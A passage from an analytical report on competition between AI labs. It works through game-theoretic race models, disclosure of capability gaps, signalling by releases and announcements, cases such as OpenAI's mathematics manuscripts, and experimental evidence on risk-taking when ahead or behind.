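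The comparison with complete ignorance is less useful in practice. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that researchers knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI was or which approach would work. A lab in 2026 can test its own models daily, so the realistic choice is between the bottom two rows, and for that comparison the formulas give no single answer.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if teams know either no one's capability or everyone's. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when they know no one's capability, and from 42% to 67% when they know everyone's. If teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk when μ is large, because it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak.

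### A mistake that both labs share

Some of these teams are uncertain, but none is mistaken, because they all know the correct odds. Studying the effect of a mistaken belief requires extending the model beyond the 2013 paper. Suppose both labs believe that the gap is *B* when it is really Δ, and each knows that the other believes it too. They choose their safety levels as if the gap were *B*, and their real capabilities then decide who wins.

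For believed gaps smaller than *e*, the leader chooses *B*/*e* and the follower (1 − *e*)*B*/*e*. The difference between the two is exactly *B*, so the leader wins if the real gap is at least as large as the believed one, and otherwise the follower wins. With *e* = 0.5:

| True gap | Believed gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Leader | 20% |
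| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Follower | 60% |

In the second row, the leader is comfortably ahead and would still have won if it had taken far more precautions. The same lab wins as in the first row, but the risk is four times as high, entirely because of belief. The second and third rows have the same risk, even though the true gap is four times as large in one as in the other. Both labs choose their precautions here based only on what they believe about the gap, and the true gap affects only which lab wins and therefore whose precautions determine the risk.

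In the last row, the leader thinks it can be careful and still win, while the follower thinks it has little chance. The follower wins because the leader slows down too much. The risk is 60%, lower than the 80% the labs would face if they knew the truth. So a false belief can make a race safer, in this case by making both labs compete less hard.

That is hard to exploit, though, because small exaggerations raise the risk. If the true gap is 0.4 and both labs believe it is 0.41, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.82, the follower chooses 0.41 and wins, and the risk jumps from 20% to 59%. The follower is always the less careful lab, so the risk jumps as soon as a mistaken belief lets it win. At *e* = 0.5, an exaggerated gap lowers the risk only if the labs believe it is more than twice its real size. At *e* = 1, the follower takes no precautions, so any exaggeration makes disaster certain.

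The jump is this sudden only because the scoring rule makes the lab with even the tiniest advantage win every time. In a real race, a lab that was slightly ahead would be only slightly more likely to win, so the change would be gradual.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model without that scoring rule. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the choices and payoffs are the same as before. If the two have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that state 1 wins is

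1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>))).

This is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses to turn votes into scores. The number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how strongly a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the higher score always wins, which gives the 2013 model as a special case.

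Luck matters most when the labs are close. Take two labs that know they are exactly equal. Each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small *δ* raises a lab's chance of winning by *mδ*/4, which is worth *es* to it, and costs it *δ*/2 in added danger. Those balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), again with a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, this gives:

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal labs |
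|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.1 |
| No limit (2013 model) | 100% | 0 |

Two equal labs that took no precautions in the 2013 model are completely safe at *m* = 4, because cutting corners gains them too little. In a shorter summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that this is why leading AI labs had published their results and still spent heavily on safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. Another possible explanation is that the labs did not yet see themselves as racing for a single prize.

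Information therefore makes both sides compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but cut corners if it reveals a close one. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is more dangerous when *m* is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Much of the danger below 6 comes from weak competitors, who keep taking risks because they don't know how far behind they are, and who win more often when luck matters more. When capabilities are public, both sides raise their safety quickly as *m* falls, even if their capabilities are close.

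Luck still matters a good deal in a race at *m* = 6, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe races above the switch as highly decisive. A score lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. The added danger from publicity also shrinks again when decisiveness is very high. The 2013 formulas, which describe unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% at these settings for both private and public information.

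Emery-Xu and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. When winner and loser contribute equally to safety and *e* = 0.9, competitors that know nobody's capability choose little more than half as much safety as before, unless they were already at the maximum. Dropping the winner-only assumption raises the risk in all three information cases, but the assumption about luck reverses the ranking of private and public information.

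Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it probably changes over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of such a change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what an extra year of effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and the work had become secret and hurried. If progress in AI comes mostly from adding computing power in predictable amounts, the race is more decisive than if it depends on ideas that any lab might have first.

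### The missile race of the 1950s

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite intercontinental missiles as a real case of private information making a race worse. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. Soviet leaders hoped that a large apparent lead would persuade the Americans to give up, but the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

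Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the claims were false, so Soviet leaders could only have proved that they were behind. In the models, revealing that wide gap would have made the race less intense, but the Soviet Union would have given up the influence it was bluffing to get.

Events after 1961 weaken the case as evidence about belief. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it added most of them after it knew it was ahead. Correcting the mistaken belief that may have started the build-up did not stop it. The race was also about how many missiles each side had, while the models describe a race to be first with a new technology.

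### Publishing the size of a lead

The extended 2013 model gives a rule for when an accurate measurement of the lead would reduce risk. Suppose both labs believe the gap is *B*, and someone publishes the true gap, Δ, while they can still change their precautions. If the true gap is larger than they thought, the risk falls because the leader has room to take more precautions. If it is smaller, publication still helps as long as Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*B*, because it stops the leader from overestimating its lead and losing to a less cautious rival. With *e* = 0.5, publication therefore raises the risk if the true gap is less than half the believed one. For example, if the labs believe the gap is 0.4, the risk is 60% before publication. Publishing a true gap of 0.3 lowers it to 40%, while publishing a true gap of 0.1 raises it to 80%.

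The effect of measuring the gap between labs depends on what they already believe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level in late November 2026. If the two labs believe their internal models are also level, a measurement could hardly make the race look closer, and it might show that one lab has time to spare. Publishing a measurement would be riskier if one lab were widely but wrongly thought to be far ahead.

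A government or industry body has to decide on a disclosure rule before it knows what the measurements will show, so it needs to know the average effect of disclosure. As described above, the models support publishing when luck plays a large part and more caution when small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues lean towards openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but they warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own. Small leads tend to become more decisive as a technology matures, so a disclosure rule that was wise at the start could become harmful later.

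These models treat the race as a single choice, after which nobody can respond. Information plays a different role when labs can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can agree to slow to the pace of safety research, with each threatening to race if the other does.

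That threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Suppose firms that do safety research advance at half their top speed, and internal models stay hidden for six months. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep holding back only if the hidden period is short enough. They race regardless of openness if the danger is too low, and can hold back even with a long hidden period if it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

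This reverses the 2013 model's advice for closely matched labs. In that model, each lab has one chance to win, so knowing that a rival is level leads it to cut safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lab can confirm that a rival has kept its word by seeing that the rival is still level.

Openness can backfire even when labs can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can permanently stop development, but whose rivals learn of this only after a random delay. In their numerical example, if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop.

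Faster news helps in that case, but the result changes when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. A firm may then prefer to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and faster news reduces the harm from waiting. In one example in the paper, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, and slow news allows both to stop together at the start. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, they can no longer do so, and every equilibrium ends in disaster until the delay falls below about 0.6. Improving monitoring only partway could therefore be worse than not improving it at all.

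Publishing the size of a lead is also different from publishing the research behind it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead. In the model, this lengthens the time three racing labs take to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts from 18 months to 69, and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the size of the fall is only illustrative.

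A tie is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model, because a tied lab can still win by cutting corners, but it is safe in Gan's, where rivals also get any progress the lab makes. Publishing a benchmark score lets rivals see that they are level without removing the prize for pulling ahead. Gan notes that real open releases also fall short of ideal sharing, because they come late, leave out some research and reach foreign competitors.

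### What the models leave out

Both the 2013 model and its successor fix capability at the start, so investors who overestimate a lab cannot make it stronger, as they can in reality. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner in their model. Whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. So money attracted by a false reputation might not make AI more dangerous, even if it speeds up development.

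The race models also assume a single race. In practice, labs release AI models every few months, and one that loses in March can win in June, so each loss matters less than the race models assume. Repeated releases also give labs a chance to learn from misjudging each other. In addition, the race models only let a lab trade safety for speed in general, while economists who study release timing treat the launch date as a separate choice.

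The models also assume that every competitor loses everything in a disaster. The maker of a released AI model would lose much less from most failures, and other people would bear much of the harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors take fewer precautions when they have less to lose from a disaster, so a lab might skip precautions on an ordinary release that it would never skip if its survival were at stake.

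Perhaps the most important omission is disagreement, since the labs in these models always agree about what they know in common. Real labs can only guess at each other's internal AI models, so they may easily have different estimates of the same gap. To extend the 2013 model once more, suppose the true gap is 0.4 and *e* = 0.5. The leader knows this and chooses a safety of 0.8, while the follower thinks the gap is only 0.1 and chooses 0.1. Each assumes that the other shares its estimate. The follower wins, and the risk is 90%. That is worse than if both had been right (20%) or both had made the follower's mistake (80%), because the leader's caution lets the reckless lab win. If instead the leader thinks the gap is 0.1 and the follower knows it is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.2, the follower chooses 0.4, and the leader wins with a risk of 80%.

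Labs can disagree about the nature of the race as well as about the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a competitor that thinks small leads hardly matter may still cut corners on safety, because it expects a rival that thinks they matter to do so first.

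## How labs signal strength by announcing and releasing models

Labs disagree about the gap between them partly because each knows its own models far better than outsiders do. A lab with a strong internal model can say so, but a lab with a weak one can make the same claim, so listeners have little reason to believe either. A signal is an action that convinces people when a claim alone would not. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, with education as his example. A degree can persuade employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find it too hard to finish. Similarly, an early release is evidence of a lab's strength only if a weaker lab would not copy it.

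### When an early release is convincing

Suppose half of all labs are strong and half are weak. A lab gains investment, customers and recruits worth 10 if outsiders are sure it is strong, 5 if they think it is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nothing if they are sure it is weak. A strong lab that releases a model early, with less testing, loses only 2 because little goes wrong, while a weak lab loses 12 because its model fails in public.

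Outsiders can trust an early release as a sign of strength if only strong labs release early. A strong lab that does so gets 10 − 2 = 8. A weak lab that copied it would get 10 − 12 = −2, so it waits. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

Now suppose that outsiders are slow to notice a bad model, so releasing early lowers a weak lab's payoff by only 3. Weak labs then release early too, and every lab gives up testing time. In this pooling equilibrium, outsiders can't use an early release to tell strong labs from weak ones, so they value each lab at 5. Strong labs end up with 3 and weak labs with 2, though all could have had 5 by waiting together. No lab waits alone, because outsiders would take that as a sign of weakness.

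| Gain from being thought strong | Cost of early release to a weak lab | Who releases early | Chance that an early releaser is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | Strong labs only | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | Every lab | 50% |
| 15 | 12 | Strong labs and a quarter of weak ones | 80% |
| 30 | 12 | Every lab | 50% |

When the gain is 15, weak labs copy until outsiders' confidence that an early releaser is strong has fallen to 80%. An early release is then worth 12 to a weak lab, which is what it loses by releasing early. A bigger gain therefore makes the signal less reliable. A lab about to sell shares has more to gain than usual from looking strong, so investors should be more skeptical of its launches then. Making a weak model look good for longer, as Meta did on Arena with a specially tuned version of Llama 4, also makes the signal less reliable.

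Only losses that a weaker lab would bear itself can discourage it from copying a stronger lab's early release. If a rushed model mostly harms its users or the public, releasing it early can be dangerous and still be a poor signal of the lab's strength.

### Announcing a model before anyone can use it

Announcing a model takes fewer resources than releasing one. Preannouncement means announcing a product before it is available, often to make customers or investors wait. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied products that become more useful as more people use them, such as computer systems. They showed that preannouncing such a product can determine which technology wins, even if everything in the announcement is true.

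Suppose 100 customers a month choose a system, and a better one will come out in six months. If they don't know about it, the old system gains 600 users, and its network may become so large that later customers choose it too. If the new system's maker announces it now and half the customers wait, the old system gains only 300 users and the new one starts with 300. Farrell and Saloner found that preannouncement can leave people worse off overall, partly because the old system's users may be stuck with a network that has stopped growing.

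Other announcements are misleading. "Vaporware" is software that a company announces long before it is ready, if it ever is. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) modeled a company that gives an unrealistically early release date to discourage a rival from developing a competing product. Its data on software launches suggested that some companies did this on purpose.

Customers have less reason to wait for an AI model than for an operating system, because many pay by the month or by use and can switch when a better one arrives. Investors and rivals are probably the more important audience for an announcement. A lab with many customers can also lose more sales by announcing an upcoming model, since some customers may put off larger purchases of its current product. Because a lab with few customers has less to lose, an announcement alone is poor evidence of strength.

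Evidence makes an announcement more convincing. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The model had written its arguments in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. But Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the results did not show how much better Astra was than the best released models.

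OpenAI had fared worse ten months earlier with a claim that took less effort to make. Some of its researchers said GPT-5 had made mathematical breakthroughs, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash and a post by Kevin Weil, a former OpenAI vice president, that is no longer on X.

Regulation could make announcements more important. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models a law that makes labs wait a fixed period between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and bars them from improving it in the meantime. Qi concludes that labs would race to declare their models finished, so the public would get worse models. This does not seem to follow from the paper's assumptions. The waiting period delays revenue equally for every announcement date, so it reduces all payoffs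 by the same proportion. The labs should therefore choose the same announcement dates as before, and the models would arrive later.

### Hiding strength

A lab that can prove its strength may still prefer to hide it, because rivals who learn of a lead may speed up. But silence can also damage a lab's reputation. Suppose that a lab's internal model is equally likely to be zero, three or six months ahead of its released one, and that the lab benefits equally from each month of hidden progress that outsiders believe it has made. If every lab stays silent, outsiders assume the average, three months. A lab with six months of progress does better by proving it. Outsiders then assume that a silent lab has made zero or three months of progress, an average of 1.5, so a lab with three months proves it too. Only labs with no hidden progress stay silent. Grossman and Milgrom separately published versions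 of this argument in 1981.

The result changes if disclosure makes rivals speed up. If that lowers the disclosing lab's payoff by 2, a lab with six months of progress still discloses, because 6 − 2 = 4 is more than the 1.5 it would get from silence. A lab with three months would get only 1 from disclosing, so it stays silent. If the reduction is 5, no lab discloses. Outsiders who treat every silent lab as weak will then underestimate some strong labs that are worried about competition.

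A lab can try to avoid this problem by showing its model to investors in confidence, but this works only if its rivals do not find out.

### The fear of missing out

Labs may also rush a release because of what they expect a rival to do, even if neither thinks it is behind. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two identical firms over two periods. Each firm can release its AI product in the first period or spend that period testing it. A product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 in each period if its maker has the whole market, while an unsafe one costs its maker *L* and leaves the market after one period. Tests catch an unsafe product with probability β and never reject a safe one.

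The products' risks are correlated, because firms build AI in similar ways. The correlation, ρ, runs from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones. A firm that releases a safe product alone in the first period gains a first-mover advantage, keeping a share *k* of more than half the market if its rival joins in the second.

Suppose that tests are perfect and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects an immediate loss of

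*X* = λ*L* − (1 − λ),

which Choi and colleagues assume is positive. Going first also brings an expected gain in the second period of

*A* = [(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)] × (*k* − ½).

The part in square brackets is the probability that both products are safe, which is when the firms share the market and the larger share matters. The firms would together earn the most if both waited, because they can learn everything from perfect tests that they would from a release.

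If its rival waits, a firm gains from releasing early only if *A* is larger than *X*. If the rival releases early, the two firms split the first-period market and its expected loss, so the firm gains from releasing early if *A* is larger than *X*/2. When *A* is between *X*/2 and *X*, each firm wants to do whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release early, a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

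With λ = 0.55, *L* = 1, ρ = 0.5 and *k* = 0.7, for example, *X* is 0.10 and *A* is about 0.065. The formulas give each firm these expected profits:

| Firm's choice | If its rival releases early | If its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 0.237 | 0.252 |
| Wait and test | 0.222 | 0.287 |

Both firms do best if both wait, but with these numbers, a firm should release early if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above about 70%. A rumor about a launch date could therefore lead both firms to stop testing, even if neither product has changed.

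Neither firm wants to release early if its rival waits, so a believable promise to wait would be enough to prevent early release. This makes the situation easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers the harmful choice whatever the other does. If *k* rises to 0.9, however, *A* becomes about 0.13, and both firms release early whatever they expect their rival to do. More similar technology also raises *A*, because it increases the chance that both products are safe and have to compete.

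The fear of missing out in this example depends on assuming that a firm with half the market faces half the liability. If an unsafe product cost its maker the full *L* regardless of market share, each firm would prefer to wait, whatever the other did. Full liability might be more realistic for a disaster that a single user could cause.

The model can also produce the opposite result, in which each firm waits for the other to test the market. Suppose the risks are identical (ρ = 1), tests catch 75% of unsafe products, λ = 0.6, *L* = 1 and *k* = 0.6. A firm that releases alone expects 0.04, while its rival learns from the outcome at no cost and expects 0.16. If both release early, each expects 0.10, and if both wait, each expects about 0.07. Waiting is better for each firm whatever the other does, so neither releases early, even though both would earn more if both did.

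Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" relative to what would maximize the firms' profits, but more entry would not necessarily be better for the public. An unsafe product may do far more harm than its maker has to pay for. When that harm is large and the second period does not count for too much more than the first, they find that society does best if neither firm releases early.

The strength of the first-mover advantage in AI is uncertain. Choi and colleagues point to three sources of it: data from users, the trouble of switching to another provider, and labs' use of their own models to build better ones. But a lab can use its best model for research without releasing it, so the third source gives it little reason to hurry a launch. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge research suggesting that the advantage from user data may be weaker in some markets.

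Test results stay private in the model, so a firm cannot reassure its rival by publishing them. Choi and colleagues cite Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) on races to invest in a risky project, where disclosing private information can either reduce or worsen the problem of premature investment.

### Restraint as a signal of safety

A lab that wants its rivals to wait needs them to believe it will wait too. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how companies and governments can make their intentions about AI believable. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through, and describes four kinds.

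| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses credibility if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Pays in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but can recover the cost over time | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

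In the brief's best-known example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product out, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic could not later recover what it gave up by waiting.

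Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were less impressed by OpenAI's signals. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. They thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed what the card showed about OpenAI's commitment to safety, even though researchers received the card well.

Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner that the paper criticized OpenAI while praising Anthropic. Altman told colleagues that such criticism from a director was damaging, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board dismissed Altman that month, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and did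 not cite the paper as a reason. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. She later said that Altman had misled other directors in an attempt to remove her after the paper came out.

Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation for safety was valuable enough to fight over, which also makes it worth faking. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. A delay is fairly easy to fake, because a lab whose model is unreliable, or that has too few chips to serve it, can postpone the launch and call the decision caution. Outsiders can credit a lab with restraint only if they know it had a model ready to release.

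The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, the Claude delay also did little to slow OpenAI, which learned of the chatbot before the delay could reassure anyone. Anthropic may still have shown restraint, but a rival that knows about a finished model has reason to worry that its maker will release it after all.

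In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the general public, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. The card dealt with the doubt about whether Anthropic had anything to hold back, but it also made the company's capabilities much more visible. Investors could take the announcement as evidence of strength, and officials could take it as evidence of caution. CSET warns that sending several signals at once can have contradictory effects. A rival that cared only about the strength would have had a reason to speed up.

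### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI showed the strength of an internal model without giving anyone access to it, by publishing 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the same model had produced the company's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the month before. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

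A correct proof of an open problem is a good signal because a weaker lab cannot easily produce one. The signal works even though the cost to OpenAI was small, as long as the cost to a weaker lab would be prohibitive. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, so readers could have a computer check them without trusting OpenAI. The proofs without Lean versions were weaker evidence at first, and one mathematician who had worked on Navier-Stokes doubted that OpenAI had checked everything properly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Three withdrawals out of 722 hardly weaken the case that the model was strong at mathematics.

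Whether the system was equally strong at other things is less certain. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argued that it might be a real step towards general intelligence or might only work in fields where a computer can check the answers. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate, but OpenAI had disclosed that it tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. Without similar figures from other labs, outsiders can't tell whether 9% is unusually good. Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in mathematics by September, and either could have had a comparable internal model. The manuscripts therefore showed OpenAI's minimum strength, but not whether it was ahead or by how much.

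OpenAI gave other reasons for publishing. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it said that it wanted to enable further progress in the field and was working to release the model responsibly. It had also published mathematics from internal models before, including its attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge, in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026). OpenAI may also have wanted credit, since a rival's model might have solved some of the same problems first.

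Outside advice probably influenced how OpenAI published the results. An independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked labs to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind such work, and OpenAI disclosed some of this. The group had also asked labs to stop testing private models on hard problems, warning of a "two-tier system" in which labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI replied that testing its internal models on mathematics helped it develop better tools for scientists.

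OpenAI may well have wanted both to help mathematicians and to impress investors. If it had only wanted to look strong, it could have published a short list of its best results, as it did in August, with less risk of embarrassing errors. But the number of manuscripts was impressive too, and the announcement had 15 million views on X within a day. Rivals learned that OpenAI had a powerful model on the way, but OpenAI gave no launch date, so they had to guess how soon they would be competing with it.

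## How people behave in experiments when ahead or behind

How rivals react to news like OpenAI's manuscripts depends partly on whether people take more risks when they think they are behind. A lab's reasons for hurrying are hard to observe from outside, so researchers have studied volunteers, athletes and contestants, whose positions and choices they can record. Most of these studies measure effort or ordinary risk-taking. The exception is a 2026 experiment in which players chose between speed and safety.

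### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

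Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

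The paper's formulas give these expected points for players who make the same move in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who always chose the safe move would have done far better than two who always chose the unsafe one. Yet players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both levels, and 64% at the lowest. This may have been reasonable, because in a nine-round race, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%.

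Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after players' behavior differed from what their original model had predicted. That group was less careful, but it also played after the other two had finished, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between risk levels were not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age and other traits.

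### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results. They cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round onwards. They use logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe move. A coefficient of *β* multiplies the odds by e^*β*, so a positive coefficient means an unsafe move is more likely.

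The clearest predictor of unsafe play was the rival's previous move. In the simpler models, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would play unsafe (coefficient 0.83 to 0.86), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the fuller models, which allow the factors to affect each other, the coefficient for a player who had just played safe was 0.64 (p = 0.001), or 0.61 (p = 0.002) after adjusting for the player's first-round choice. Another analysis in the paper, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, produced a smaller coefficient of 0.28 (p = 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for significance). The strength of the response is therefore uncertain.

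The evidence on position is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 in the full model that adjusts for the first-round choice, so leaders were more careful. This barely reached significance (p = 0.048). Without the adjustment, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own previous move. If that move was unsafe, the model adds 0.466 (p = 0.011), which is enough to reverse the sign. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation:

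| Previous round | Coefficient for a one-step lead | Chance of an unsafe move, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The paper reports a significance test only for the first of these four effects, and that effect applies to a minority of rounds. Players chose the unsafe move 58% of the time, so if they had chosen independently, both would have played safe in about 17% of rounds. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since players tended to copy each other.

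Averaged over all situations, leaders were slightly less careful than followers, but neither coefficient (0.106 and 0.065) was significant at the usual threshold. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this because only unsafe moves gain ground on a rival. The effect of position is hard to isolate because people who like unsafe moves tend to end up ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

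The rules also gave followers a reason to play unsafe that had nothing to do with fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win could make unsafe moves without risk and earn more points in every round. In one of the paper's calculations, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90% is to start safe and then copy the rival, partly because a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival never risks a setback. A real lab's model can still cause an accident even if the lab loses the race.

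The word "drives" in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper overstates their results. It implies a cause, but they acknowledge that their coefficients are associations, and the coefficient for falling behind is significant in only one of the two full models. The results therefore only partly support the 2013 race model's prediction that followers are less careful than leaders. A title about copying a rival's unsafe moves would have fitted the results better. If labs behave in the same way, news that a rival has skipped its safety tests could do more harm than news that it has a better model.

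### Risk-taking in sport

Weightlifters announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can measure intended risk separately from performance. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition, so differences in talent or training between athletes can't explain the results.

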